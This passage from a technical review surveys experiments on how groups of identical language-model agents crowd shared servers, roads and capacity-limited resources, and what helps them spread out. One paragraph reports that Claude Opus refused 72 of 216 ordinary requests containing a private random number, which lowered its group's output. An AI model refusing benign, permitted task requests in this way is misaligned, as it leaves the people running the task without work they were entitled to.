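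If agents could see one another's numbers, the two with the highest could use B, and the group would always complete eight jobs. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) describes a general method of this kind, in which identical agents exchange random bit strings and take different roles according to a fixed ordering of the strings. A scheduler that assigned two agents to B would achieve the same result without randomness.

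### Private numbers without a rule

Sol's agents spread out when each had a private number, even without instructions for using it. In a test with 24 groups per condition, adding only the number raised completions from 6.00 to 7.50. The agents apparently used the number to choose a server, since none of the 150 with a number below 0.7 chose B, but 44 of the 66 with a higher number did.

In the five-model comparison, the number raised Sol's completions from 6.00 to 7.38 and Gemini's from 4.88 to 7.42. Gemini's share of requests to A also rose from 32% to 80%, so the number both separated its agents and corrected its preference for the smaller server. Luna and Haiku still sent nearly all their requests to A.

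Opus refused 72 of 216 requests that contained a number, and its completions fell from 6.00 to 5.71. Of the 144 requests it sent, 137 succeeded, so refusals caused more of the loss than crowding did. Ezaki and colleagues draw no conclusion about how Opus would have divided the jobs if it had always answered.

The gain could have come from agents having a number at all or from their having different numbers. To find out which, the researchers gave all nine agents in a group either the same number or different ones. Both conditions used the same 24 numbers equally often, so they had the same set of 216 prompts and differed only in how the prompts were grouped.

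| Model | No number | Same number | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Haiku | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Sol's agents chose A 160 times out of 216 when their group shared a number and 158 times when it did not. Both shares are close to that of the best identical rule, but groups with a shared number completed on average over two fewer jobs, because their agents tended to make the same choice. Seventeen of these groups sent every request to A, and the other seven sent most of theirs to B and completed only two to four jobs.

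This comparison is strong evidence that differences within the group produced the gain for Sol and Gemini, but it doesn't show that any kind of difference would have the same effect. The prompt called the number a "private draw", which may have suggested drawing lots, and Ezaki and colleagues did not test other labels.

### Shared identifiers

An earlier experiment by the same group shows that agents can also use numbers nobody intended as a source of randomness. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026, *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*) formed groups of four agents that each decided whether to participate in a task. The shared goal was to get the participating fraction f close to one third, and the loss was (f − 1/3)². The lowest possible loss is 0.007, when exactly one agent participates. If each agent participates independently with probability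 one third, the average loss is 0.056.

The prompts contained an agent identifier, a long string of digits and letters. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash mostly treated the identifier as a number and participated if it fell in the lowest third of the possible range. When each agent had a different random identifier, their losses were between 0.04 and 0.05, slightly lower than for independent choices. When all four agents had the same identifier, about 90% of groups were unanimous, and the losses rose to 0.21 and 0.19. GPT-6 Luna's choices depended less on the identifier, and only a third of its groups were unanimous.

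Giving agents different identifiers could also fail. Many computer systems create identifiers that begin with the current time, so those created together share their first digits. In 2026, such identifiers fall near the bottom of the range. Sol and Gemini therefore participated about 95% of the time, and their losses rose above 0.36. Agents in a real fleet often have different job numbers, but a model may not treat them as different when it chooses.

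Ezaki and colleagues also told agents to participate at random with probability one third, independently of the others. With a shared identifier, 61% of Sol's groups and 69% of Gemini's were still unanimous. Supplying a random number from outside was much more reliable than telling agents to randomize. GPT-6 Luna, Sol and Gemini used the supplied number correctly in all 768 decisions.

### Other tests of identical agents

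Similar failures occur in tests without servers. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 language models and a group of people questions with many valid answers, such as naming a city. Two copies of the same model agreed 27% of the time even when different answers earned a reward, compared with 3.5% for two people. When matching answers were rewarded instead, the models agreed 72% of the time and people 31%.

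Making the models' output more random helped copies give different answers but made it harder for them to give the same answer. Pairs of different models agreed less often, and so did copies told to list many answers and choose one at random. Telling a model that it was playing an identical copy had little effect on average. In a cooperative game in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), the same information made results worse.

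*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models that were told they were playing copies of themselves. The hardest games were those that required the copies to choose different actions, and several small open models came close to the worst possible result. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did well in most two-player games, but the study did not test them in larger groups. Success with one partner is weak evidence that a model would succeed in a group of nine, where each agent has to coordinate with eight others.

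Giving agents different roles helps only if they use the roles to divide the work. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had two agents collect balls. An agent could take a ball only if the other did not reach for it in the same step. The researchers labelled one agent "Leader" and the other "Follower". With the models' randomness turned off, the pair never finished the task, because the labels did not assign particular balls to each agent. Randomness alone is also unreliable, because two agents that choose among K targets with the same probabilities pick different ones with probability at most 1 − 1/K.

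Yuan and colleagues then had each agent first work out from its role and the scene how the team should divide the work. On their own tasks, some of which required agents to act together, this raised the success rate to 99.6%, compared with 71.1% when agents tried to predict one another. This suggests that the server experiment could name the two agents that should use B, or give every agent a numbered role and a way to turn those numbers into server assignments.

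### When crowding one server costs nothing

Unanimous choices don't always waste capacity. Suppose n jobs are waiting, server A can process a jobs per round, server B can process b, and h rounds remain. If all agents choose A in every round, Ezaki and colleagues calculate the number of jobs lost as

min{n, h(a + b)} − min{n, ha}.

The first term is the most jobs both servers could complete, and the second is what A can complete alone. The loss is zero whenever A can complete all the jobs before the deadline. It cannot exceed hb, the total capacity of the server the agents ignore. In the main test, B had a quarter of the capacity. If the two servers had equal capacity and plenty of jobs were waiting, unanimous choices would waste half the capacity.

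The researchers tested the formula with Luna and Haiku by changing one condition at a time.

| Setting | Predicted loss | Haiku | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine jobs, capacities six and two, one round | 2 | 2.00 | 1.96 |
| A's capacity reduced to three | 2 | 2.00 | 1.25 |
| Only six jobs left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two rounds left | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Luna lost less than predicted when A's capacity was three, because about 9% of its agents chose B. But this was also the setting where showing the record of A's success clearly did harm. Without the record, 36% of Luna's agents chose A, and the group completed 4.71 of a possible five jobs. With the record, 91% chose A and the group completed 3.75.

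With two rounds left, A completed six jobs in the first round and the other three in the second, so every job met its deadline. Good use of both servers would have completed eight in the first round. Crowding can therefore delay jobs even when the formula gives a loss of zero. The formula also depends on servers working at full capacity even when they receive too many requests. If an overloaded server rejected every request, as in the seven-agent case below, all nine agents on A would fail.

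## Fifty agents choosing between two roads

In the main server test, each agent made only one decision, so it could not learn from the crowding it caused. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, gave agents 60 rounds in which to learn. In each round, a simulated morning, fifty agents chose between two identical roads. If n of the N agents take a road, the trip on that road takes 20 + 80n/N minutes.

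Each agent was a separate call to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, which answered without reasoning first. A random draw assigned each agent a road on the first day. From the second day on, each agent saw the rules, its own road and travel time on up to five previous days, and sometimes a traffic report. The prompt included an instruction to consider how other drivers might react to the same information. The agents could not communicate with each other.

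With 25 agents on each road, everyone travels for 60 minutes, and an agent that switched alone would travel for 61.6, so every even split is an equilibrium. No other split is an equilibrium, because an agent on the busier road could save time by switching. There are about 1.26 × 10¹⁴ ways to choose which 25 agents take the first road, and all of these equilibria have the lowest possible average travel time, so the price of anarchy is 1. The ten tasks on the network with a transfer link had only 252 equilibria, yet the worst of those took 20% longer than the best. The number of equilibria therefore does not indicate how slow they are. The agents' difficulty was reaching any equilibrium at all.

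### Four traffic reports

The researchers compared four conditions, with ten runs of each. In each run, agents received no report, yesterday's travel times on both roads, a tip naming the less crowded road, or the same tip with a warning that many drivers would probably see it and switch, so the road might become congested. The table covers rounds 6 to 60.

| Report | Average travel time | Agents on the busier road | Agents switching each day | Agents taking yesterday's emptier road |
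|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 min | 98% | 99% | 96% |
| Travel times | 71 min | 73% | 66% | 69% |
| Tip | 64 min | 63% | 71% | 54% |
| Tip and warning | 95 min | 96% | 7% | 4% |

If every agent had tossed a fair coin each morning, the average would have been 60.8 minutes, better than in any of the four conditions.

Average travel times were almost the same in the first and last conditions, even though the agents made opposite choices. If a share p of the agents takes one road, the average travel time is 60 + 160(p − ½)² minutes, so it depends only on how far the split is from even. Without a report, nearly all agents chose the road that had been emptier the day before and filled it. After the warning, nearly all of them avoided that road.

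### Why agents that react together overshoot

In one run without a report, the split on the second day was 29 to 21. The next day, everyone on the slower road moved to the faster one and only two agents moved the opposite way, which left 2 agents on one road and 48 on the other. From then on, almost everyone changed roads every day.

Rosenthal's potential shows how this differs from one-at-a-time improvement. At 29 to 21, the potential is 2,065.6 minutes. If agents moved one at a time, the first to leave the busier road would save 11.2 minutes and lower the potential by the same amount. The second would save 8 minutes, the third 4.8 and the fourth 1.6. The roads would then be evenly used, the potential would be 2,040 minutes, and a fifth agent would have no reason to move. But all 29 agents acted on the same information, before any could see what the others had done. That morning's moves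 raised the potential to 2,886.4 minutes.

*Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, 2017) proves that agents can also cycle when they adjust probabilities instead of switching outright. In its simplest example, two agents share two identical servers. After each round, an agent multiplies its probability of choosing each server by a factor that is smaller the slower the server was in that round, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

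Whether the agents settle can depend on the exact factor. Suppose both agents choose the first server with probability 90%. With the factor (1 − ε)^cost and a learning rate ε very close to 1, the probability falls to 14% after one round. The agents have overshot and end up in a permanent cycle. With the factor 1 − ε × cost and the same ε, the probability falls to 50%, the symmetric mixed equilibrium. Palaiopanos and colleagues prove that under the second rule the expected potential falls in every round until the probabilities stop changing. This holds in every congestion game, even if all agents update at once, as long as the factor stays positive.

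For a large population of drivers who follow the first rule, Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, reduce the process to one equation. If x is the share on the first road today, tomorrow's share is

x / [x + (1 − x) exp(a(x − b))].

Here b is the equilibrium share, and a increases with traffic and the learning rate. Near the equilibrium, each round multiplies the deviation by 1 − ab(1 − b), which is 1 − a/4 for identical roads. If a is 6, the factor is −0.5, so drivers overshoot by half as much each round. If a is above 8, the factor is below −1, and the swings grow until the population alternates between two lopsided splits. At a = 10, the share on the first road alternates between about 14.5% and 85.5%, and the total cost is 1.5 times the minimum. As a increases further, the cost approaches twice the minimum, the worst possible, although the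 price of anarchy is still 1.

Both roads include the same fixed 20 minutes, which cancel out, so the equation also fits the two-road game. A population following this rule would never stop overshooting if each extra minute on a road cut the odds of choosing it by more than about 5%.

If the roads differ, enough traffic makes the daily split of drivers chaotic, and from many starting points it never settles into a repeating pattern. Each road's share of drivers, averaged over time, still exactly equals its equilibrium share, so an operator that checked only average loads would not detect the chaos.

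*Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to agents with different learning rates and starting beliefs. Fast learning still makes the split between the roads unstable and raises the average travel time, while agents that learn slowly enough settle at an equilibrium.

Learning theory is a less reliable guide to how language-model agents will respond to information. Ezaki and colleagues also simulated simple drivers that usually favor the road with the lower estimated travel time. These drivers averaged 61 minutes when each learned only from its own trips. When all saw both roads' times, they began to oscillate and averaged 91 minutes. The same information reduced the GPT agents' average from 96 to 71 minutes.

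### How agents see earlier rounds

Average loads also hid large swings in an earlier experiment with language-model agents. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025), Goodyear, Guo and Johari had 18 agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4o choose routes for 40 rounds. The experiment used two networks with known equilibria, on which other researchers had already tested people.

Each route in the first network has one link that costs 210 points and another that costs 10 points for every user. At equilibrium, nine of the 18 agents take each route, and every agent pays 300. The second network adds a free link that joins the two links whose cost depends on use, which creates a third route. This combined route is always the cheapest, because it replaces a link that costs 210 with one that costs at most 180. At the only equilibrium, all 18 agents take it and pay 360, so the extra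 link leaves everyone worse off.

The prompts presented earlier rounds in eight ways, one for each combination of three two-way choices. Agents saw either the full transcript of their exchanges or a short summary, either their payoffs or their regret (how many more points the best route would have earned them), and either everyone's choices or only their own.

On the first network, most versions produced average loads close to nine on each route. But with full transcripts, the emptier route carried only about 15% of the agents in a typical round, compared with about 40% with summaries. If those splits held steady, they would cost each agent an average of 344 points with full transcripts and 304 with summaries.

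The next table gives the average number of agents that took the combined route on the second network, where all 18 take it at equilibrium.

| History in the prompt | Payoffs, everyone's choices | Payoffs, own choices | Regret, everyone's choices | Regret, own choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 4.7 | 8.3 | 9.9 | 17.5 |
| Summary | 10.9 | 15.9 | 17.4 | 17.7 |

Summaries, regret and a view limited to the agent's own choices each brought play closer to equilibrium. Agents that received all three came closest, and were closer than the people in the original laboratory experiment, where an average of 14.8 out of 18 took the combined route. On the first network, summaries helped most and regret made less difference, since neither route is better once the agents are evenly split. Agents that saw only their own choices also switched routes less often on both networks.

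Goodyear and colleagues suggest, based on the agents' explanations, that full transcripts led the agents to respond mainly to the latest round. Agents that move simultaneously overshoot for the same reason. But being close to equilibrium is not always desirable, since on the second network, agents that often missed the equilibrium paid less than those that found it.

These results seem to conflict with the two-road experiment, where agents that saw only their own recent trips oscillated the most. But the GPT-4o agents saw every earlier round and reasoned step by step before choosing, while the GPT-5.4 mini agents saw five days of history and answered immediately. Neither experiment shows which difference mattered.

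### Crowding that lasts

The warned agents stayed on a crowded road while the other was nearly empty. Drivers who choose whichever road was faster yesterday would not do this, although they can oscillate between the two. At a split of 47 to 3, an agent on the crowded road travels for 95.2 minutes. If it switched alone, it would be the fourth agent on the other road and travel for 26.4 minutes. The crowded state is therefore not an equilibrium, or even an approximate one unless agents accept travel times 3.6 times as long as necessary. Yet when Ezaki and colleagues continued all ten warned runs to round 100, none left this state.

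The warning predicted a rush to the emptier road, so agents stayed off it. That road was therefore still emptier the next day, when the report named it again. Experience didn't end this pattern. In similar runs with 20 agents, only 3% switched after a slow trip, and the few that had tried the empty road always went back to the crowded one. Of 2,750 sampled explanations, 89% mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road, though such explanations may not show how a model reached its choice.

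When the report included yesterday's travel times as well as the tip and warning, the average fell only from 95 to 86 minutes. About 13% of agents took the emptier road, although they could see how much faster it had been. Adding the travel times to the tip alone raised the average from 64 to 80 minutes, because 82% of agents then followed the tip.

The crowding depended on the current message. When the researchers replaced the tip and warning with travel times on day 31, at least 96% of agents took the emptier road that day. This moved the crowd to the other road, so the average travel time was still 94 to 100 minutes. The swings then shrank, and the average from day 36 to day 50 was 67 to 74 minutes. In the reverse test, no agent took the recommended road on the first day with the warning. Wording also mattered. A stronger warning put almost every agent on one road, while one of two paraphrases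 led to more switching and an average of 83 minutes.

### Other models and reasoning

Ezaki and colleagues repeated the tip and the warning with other models and settings. They call a run frozen if the busier road carries at least 75% of agents on average, at most 20% switch per day, and the same road stays busier for at least ten days in a row. Each entry in the table summarizes five runs.

| Model | Average time: tip → warning | Agents following the tip: tip → warning | Frozen runs with warning |
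|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, no reasoning | 65 → 94 min | 56% → 4% | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, low reasoning | 67 → 70 min | 69% → 26% | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, medium reasoning | 62 → 75 min | 58% → 21% | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 68 → 78 min | 35% → 19% | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna, medium reasoning | 92 → 90 min | 5% → 7% | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85 → 88 min | 26% → 13% | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78 → 83 min | 24% → 13% | 0 |

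Reasoning had opposite effects on the two GPT models. It helped GPT-5.4 mini agents that had been warned avoid the worst crowding, but it made GPT-6 Luna's agents crowd one road even without a warning. Medium reasoning is Luna's default setting, so a developer who left it unchanged would get this crowding. Luna's agents mentioned other drivers' reactions in 88% of their explanations after the bare tip, so they apparently thought of those reactions without being warned.

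Claude's and Gemini's agents also tended to avoid the recommended road before any warning, so the warning had less to change. Claude had no frozen runs partly because of how a frozen run is defined. Three of its five warned runs missed the limit on switching by less than one percentage point, and their averages were between 89 and 92 minutes.

### Warning only some agents

The researchers gave some agents in each group of 20 the tip and warning, and gave the rest yesterday's travel times. The average travel time was 71 minutes with no warned agents, 65 with 5, 69 with 10, 80 with 15 and 95 with 20. A few warnings helped because the two kinds of agents err in opposite directions. About 70% of agents that see travel times take the emptier road, compared with 4% of warned agents. If 30% receive the warning, about half of all agents should take each road.

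With five warned agents, these percentages imply an average of about 60 minutes, but the observed average was 65, so the agents' tendencies must have shifted or varied from day to day. As with the private random numbers in the server experiment, the gain came from giving identical agents different inputs. In groups of 50, the best mixture averaged 63.5 minutes, hardly better than the 64.4 when everyone got the bare tip.

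### People on the same roads

The researchers also recruited 240 people to play in twelve groups of 20 for 40 rounds, with a bonus for shorter travel times. The groups averaged 62.0 minutes when they saw travel times and 61.8 when they saw the tip and warning. If each person chose a road by coin toss, the expected average would be 62.0. Groups of 20 agents given the same reports averaged 73 and 96 minutes, respectively.

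People differed from one another much more than agents did. Some people usually followed the tip, others usually avoided it, and most kept to their habits throughout the game. Among warned agents, 98 of 100 followed the tip less than a tenth of the time. The lasting differences among people may have kept the human groups balanced, but the experiment did not isolate their effect. The comparison is also uneven, because only the agents were instructed to think about how others would react.

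Another 240 people then shared the roads with GPT-5.4 mini agents in 24 groups, all with the tip and warning. The researchers told the participants that some players were AI agents but not how many.

| Agents and people | Whole group | Agents' seats | People's seats | People following the tip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 15 | 61 min | 61 min | 61 min | 65% |
| 10 and 10 | 62 min | 67 min | 57 min | 83% |
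| 15 and 5 | 71 min | 80 min | 44 min | 91% |

The agents kept avoiding the recommended road, and people learned to take it. In groups with 15 agents, the share of people on that road rose from 62% in the first few rounds to 95% in the last ten. People learned this without knowing how many agents were present. On average, they estimated the agents' share at between 63% and 69%, whether the true share was 25%, 50% or 75%.

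If all 15 agents take one road and all five people the other, the agents travel for 80 minutes and the people for 40. No person can do better by switching, since joining the agents would take 84 minutes, but an agent that switched alone would travel for only 44. The people's choices brought these groups close to the best split possible given what the agents did, but the people got most of the benefit. Across all the mixed groups, 129 of the 240 people averaged less than 60 minutes, and none of the agents did. If the agents had been running errands for clients, the clients would have borne the delay.

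The statistical test treats the sets of groups as independent, although some shared recruitment periods, so it may overstate how certain the result is. Still, every group with 15 agents had a more uneven split than every group with five or ten.

Some agents can also do better than others when everyone is trying to find the faster route. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos, 2026) simulates commuters who learn at different speeds and finds that fast learners gain more from new routes before the others adapt. The paper measures inefficiency with a price of learning, the expected total cost of agents' current behavior divided by the lowest possible cost, whether or not the agents are at equilibrium. This ratio is about 1.6 for the 50 warned agents and about 1.2 for the groups with 15 agents and five people.

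## Seven agents and a resource with a hard limit

On the two roads, crowding made trips longer, but every agent arrived. Some resources fail as soon as demand passes a limit. For example, a hospital's wireless channel may lose urgent alerts if too many devices transmit at once. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) studies seven agents (N = 7) that share a resource with such a limit, C. In each round, an agent either tries to use the resource or holds back. If at most C of the N agents try, those that tried win. If more try, the resource overloads and those that held back win.

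This is a form of the El Farol bar problem, which the economist W. Brian Arthur posed in 1994. A hundred people decide independently whether to visit a bar in Santa Fe that is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 come. In Johnson's version, agents can get stuck in an overload because none of them gains by leaving.

### Fifty-six equilibria

A winner scores +1 and a loser −1. With seven agents and a limit of two, the possibilities are as follows.

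| Agents that try | Score for trying | Score for holding back | Score of a user that leaves | Score of an agent that joins | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | −1 | – | +1 | no |
| 1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | no |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | yes |
| 3 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | yes |
| 4 to 6 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | no |
| 7 | −1 | – | +1 | – | no |

When two agents try to use the resource, both win and have no reason to leave. The other five lose, but if one of them joined, it would be the third user and still lose. Any two users therefore form an equilibrium, and there are 21 possible pairs.

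When three agents try, all three lose. If one left, the other two could use the resource, but the one that left would still lose, because holding back wins only during an overload. The four agents that hold back win, and any of them would lose by joining. Any three agents trying is therefore also an equilibrium, which adds 35 equilibria. In all 56 equilibria, some agents try while others hold back, so the seven agents are never all treated alike.

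Holding back works like a second resource with a limit of four. The two limits add up to six, so with seven agents one side is always over its limit. Both load patterns can be equilibria only because some agents are exactly indifferent between the two sides, as Bilò and colleagues' result for parallel servers requires. An indifferent agent can also switch sides without lowering its own payoff, which moves the group from one equilibrium to another. If one randomly chosen agent reconsidered at a time, and tossed a coin whenever it was indifferent, all 56 equilibria would become equally common in the long run. The resource is overloaded in 35 of them, so it would be overloaded 62.5% of the time.

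The second kind of equilibrium is worse if we count the users who get the resource, since none do, compared with two in the first kind. But it is better if we count winners, since it has four, the most possible, and the first kind has two.

Johnson motivates the game by noting that every attempt uses battery power or computing time, but the scores leave this out. Subtracting even a small amount for each attempt would break the tie for the three losing users and remove all 35 overloaded equilibria. These equilibria also disappear if holding back earns a fixed score between those for a failed and a successful attempt. Whitehead (2008), in *Three Essays on Bounded Rationality and Individual Learning in Repeated Games*, analyzes this version as a congestion game and proves that only the assignments with exactly C users are equilibria, 21 in this case.

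### What the language models contribute

Johnson ran the seven agents on six small language models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, with 124 to 410 million parameters. One model served two agents. The prompts contained no instructions and didn't state the limit or the number of agents. Each prompt was only a string of digits, such as "3,1,2,4,", that recorded how many agents had tried to use the resource in recent rounds, and the model predicted the next digit.

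A program outside the model then added up the probabilities that the model gave to the digits from 0 to C. The sum, L, is the model's forecast of the chance that demand will stay within the limit. Each agent also had a disposition d between 0 and 1, and the program made it try with probability

dL + (1 − d)(1 − L).

An agent with d = 1 follows the forecast, and an agent with d = 0 does the opposite. Johnson compared five levels of sophistication.

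| Level | Language models | Dispositions | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none: each agent tries with probability C/N | – | no |
| 2 | identical | adapt | no |
| 3 | different | all follow the forecast | no |
| 4 | different | adapt | no |
| 5 | different | adapt | yes |

Johnson calculated the overload for the first two levels and simulated the other three, running 20 random seeds of 500 rounds at each limit from 1 to 6. Below a limit of four, level 1 had the least overload, followed by level 3, which has diversity without learning. Level 2 had the most, because identical agents that learn can all move together. At limits of four or more, levels 4 and 5 did best, with almost no overload once C/N exceeded 0.6. The curves for all five levels crossed near C/N = 0.5. Johnson concludes that diverse models and learning do harm when a resource is scarce and help when it is plentiful.

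A simpler explanation is that the added rules fix the average demand. At levels 4 and 5, the seven dispositions start evenly spaced from 0 to 1, so they add up to 3.5. If the models agree on a forecast L, the expected number of users is 3.5L + 3.5(1 − L) = 3.5, whatever L is. Seven agents that toss fair coins also average 3.5 users. The next table gives the calculated overload rates for two kinds of coin toss.

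| Limit | Each agent tries with probability C/7 | Each agent tries with probability 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The fair coins show the same pattern as Johnson's sophisticated agents, including the crossover between limits of three and four. At a limit of one, the coins overload the resource 94% of the time, compared with 91.5% for Johnson's level 5 agents. The match need not be exact, because the models' forecasts differ and the dispositions change during a run. But we should expect a crossover near one half when we compare a rule that aims at the limit with agents whose demand stays near half the population.

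The comparison also gives level 1 an advantage, because it uses a probability of C/N and so has to know both C and N, which the other agents don't know. Johnson advises a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations to run identical cheap software on all the cars, but to invest in diverse models and learning if it has five stations. The case for the cheap software depends on telling it how many cars and stations there are.

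### Winners that get nothing

When the limit was one, level 5 agents that tended to follow the forecast won 84.2% of the time, even though the resource was overloaded in 91.5% of rounds. Johnson describes this as individual success amid collective failure.

An agent can win by using the resource only when there is no overload, and 8.5% of rounds had no overload. At least 75.7 of the 84.2 percentage points must therefore come from holding back while others overloaded the resource. The followers did well by the game's scoring, but a device that needed to transmit data would have sent none in those rounds.

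The groups at level 5, which Johnson calls tribes, come from another added program that lets agents build up loyalty to a group and move to one with similar dispositions when that loyalty falls. The seven agents usually split into groups of three, three and one. In the run Johnson shows in detail, one group had the three agents with the highest starting dispositions, another had the three with the lowest, and the agent in the middle was alone. Johnson reports that the crossover also appears with random starting dispositions, but leaves open whether agents would form such groups without the program.

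With 15 agents, adding groups reduced overload by 11.9 percentage points at C/N = 0.4 and increased it by 8.9 points at 0.67. Johnson attributes the reduction to small groups making demand steadier than one large herd would. This explanation works only if average demand is no higher than the limit. At a limit of one, an overload rate of 91.5% implies average demand of at least 1.8, so steadier demand would tend to make overloads more frequent.

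### Larger commercial models

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, tested commercial models that made the decision themselves. They ran 43 experiments of 30 to 100 rounds, with three or four agents and a limit of one or two. Each agent knew the number of players and the limit, saw attendance in the last five to ten rounds, and was told to maximize its total score. The agents could not communicate. Most had a short personality description, such as cautious or optimistic.

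With four agents and a limit of two, groups of larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds. Groups of smaller models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) did so in 53.8%. If each agent had independently tried to use the resource with probability C/N, here 1/2, the overload rate would have been 31.25%.

Self-interested agents should not be expected to reach that benchmark. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium for these scores, each agent tries with probability 0.65 and the resource is overloaded 57% of the time. The smaller models overloaded it at close to this rate, and the larger ones did so more often.

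The evidence that size caused the difference is weak. Mori and Johnson give no margins of error and acknowledge that personalities and the method of adding randomness may have differed between the two sets of runs. Personality made a much larger difference than the 19 points between model sizes. In groups of three larger models with a limit of one, cautious agents overloaded the resource in 25% of rounds, contrarians in 70%, agents told to expect patterns to repeat in 81%, and optimists in 89%.

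Their figures may also conflict. They classify 19 of the 20 agents in the four-agent runs with larger models as "Aggressive". Aggressive agents took part in an overload in 20.6% of rounds on average. An overload requires at least three of the four agents, so a 72.5% overload rate means the average agent took part in one in at least 54% of rounds. If these are the same runs, the 19 agents would bring the average for all 42 Aggressive agents above 20.6% even if the other 23 never took part in an overload.

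Other research only partly supports this. A literature summary in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that more capable models play more deterministically, which could make identical agents crowd together. But Sinishaw and colleagues found that model size did not predict success when copies of a model had to coordinate. Ezaki and colleagues saw both small and large models crowd one server in the experiment with sixteen agents.

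Mori and Johnson suggest that agents overload the resource because they reason alike and so act together. If every pair of N agents has correlation ρ, the variance of demand rises by a factor of 1 + (N − 1)ρ. But in the groups with a shared personality, Mori and Johnson's diversity measure implies a typical correlation of at most about 0.14, positive or negative. If three optimists each tried to use the resource in 79% of rounds, they would overload it 89% of the time even if they acted independently. In those groups, how often the agents try explains the overload better than coordination does.

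### Whether agents settle

Neither study reports how often its agents were at an equilibrium. In Johnson's experiment, average demand stayed at three or four users even when the limit was above four. With a limit of six, an equilibrium requires six or seven users, so agents that did not use the resource were usually passing up a certain win. With a limit of one, an equilibrium requires one or two users, so average demand of 3.5 would be too high. Three or four users can be an equilibrium at limits in between, but the agents' random choices would keep disturbing it. The stable groups in the level 5 runs consist of agents with similar dispositions, which can still act differently from round to round.

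Mori and Johnson sorted their agents into three types after the runs. Nearly half tried to use the resource in about 85% of rounds, a quarter tried in about 20%, and the rest were in between. The types partly reflect the agents' assigned personalities. Three agents tried in every round and never got the resource. They may have had no scoring incentive to stop, because when exactly one agent too many tries, an agent that drops out still loses.

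In theory, simple learners can do better. Whitehead studies agents that start with some inclination toward each action and add each payoff to their inclination toward the action that earned it. When holding back has a fixed payoff and all payoffs are positive, the agents eventually split into C that always use the resource and others that almost never do. An agent that rarely uses the resource tends to find it crowded and learns to stay away, while regular users usually get a good payoff and keep going.

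This can take a very long time. *Reinforcement Learning in a Nonstationary Environment* (Bell, 1999) tested the same learning rule on one agent while 29 others attended at random. Staying home was the better choice, but the agent's probability of going rose from 60% to about 80% and was still high after 50,000 rounds. When many agents learned together, total attendance often settled quickly even though individual behavior did not.

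Even if agents reached the symmetric mixed equilibrium, their average payoff would be low. Bell gives an example with 100 people and room for 60, where a visit is worth 2.02 if the bar is uncrowded and nothing if it is crowded, and staying home is worth 1.02. At equilibrium, everyone goes with probability 0.6 and gets 1.02 on average, the same as staying home. If everyone went with probability 0.5, the average payoff would be about 1.50. With exactly 60 visitors, it would be 1.62.

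Communication does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) let 20 language-model agents talk to one another. The agents formed social groups, and attendance fluctuated slightly above the bar's capacity.

### Rate limits and queues

A hard limit need not make every user lose. If Johnson's resource rejected only the excess requests, as the servers in the sixteen-agent experiment did, and attempts carried no penalty, all seven agents could try in every round and two would always succeed. This would be an equilibrium that treats all agents alike and wastes no capacity.

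Language-model services with rate limits also reject individual requests, but agents that handle rejections badly can cause all the agents to fail. Agyemang and colleagues simulated coding agents that each made a series of requests to a service with a limit of 50 requests per minute. An agent failed permanently at its first unrecoverable error. All the agents finished when there were five, but every agent failed when there were 10, 20 or 50. A shared proxy that spaced out requests and retried rejected ones reduced failures to 10% or less. Agyemang and colleagues warn that when agents retry separately, their requests tend to arrive together and hit the limit again.

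Ten agents using local model servers all finished without the proxy because those servers queued excess requests. When delay rises gradually, agents can see congestion building and still get an answer. In Johnson's game, by contrast, a user scores the same whether demand exceeds the limit by one or by five.

A queue can stay overloaded after a burst of demand ends if agents give up and retry. In *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, Zhang and Wang (2026) sent requests to a language-model server at 60% of its capacity, with one 107-second burst at 270%. Clients gave up on an attempt after two minutes and retried up to three times. Without retries, the server recovered eight to nine minutes after the burst. With retries, and with the server still processing abandoned attempts, it delivered no responses to requests that arrived in the twelve minutes after the burst. Four attempts per request raise a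 60% load to 240% of capacity, which keeps the server overloaded.

A server can therefore stay healthy or overloaded at the same rate of new requests, depending on its history. The overloaded state resembles a bad equilibrium, because a single client that stopped retrying would barely shorten the queue and would lose its own chance of getting an answer.

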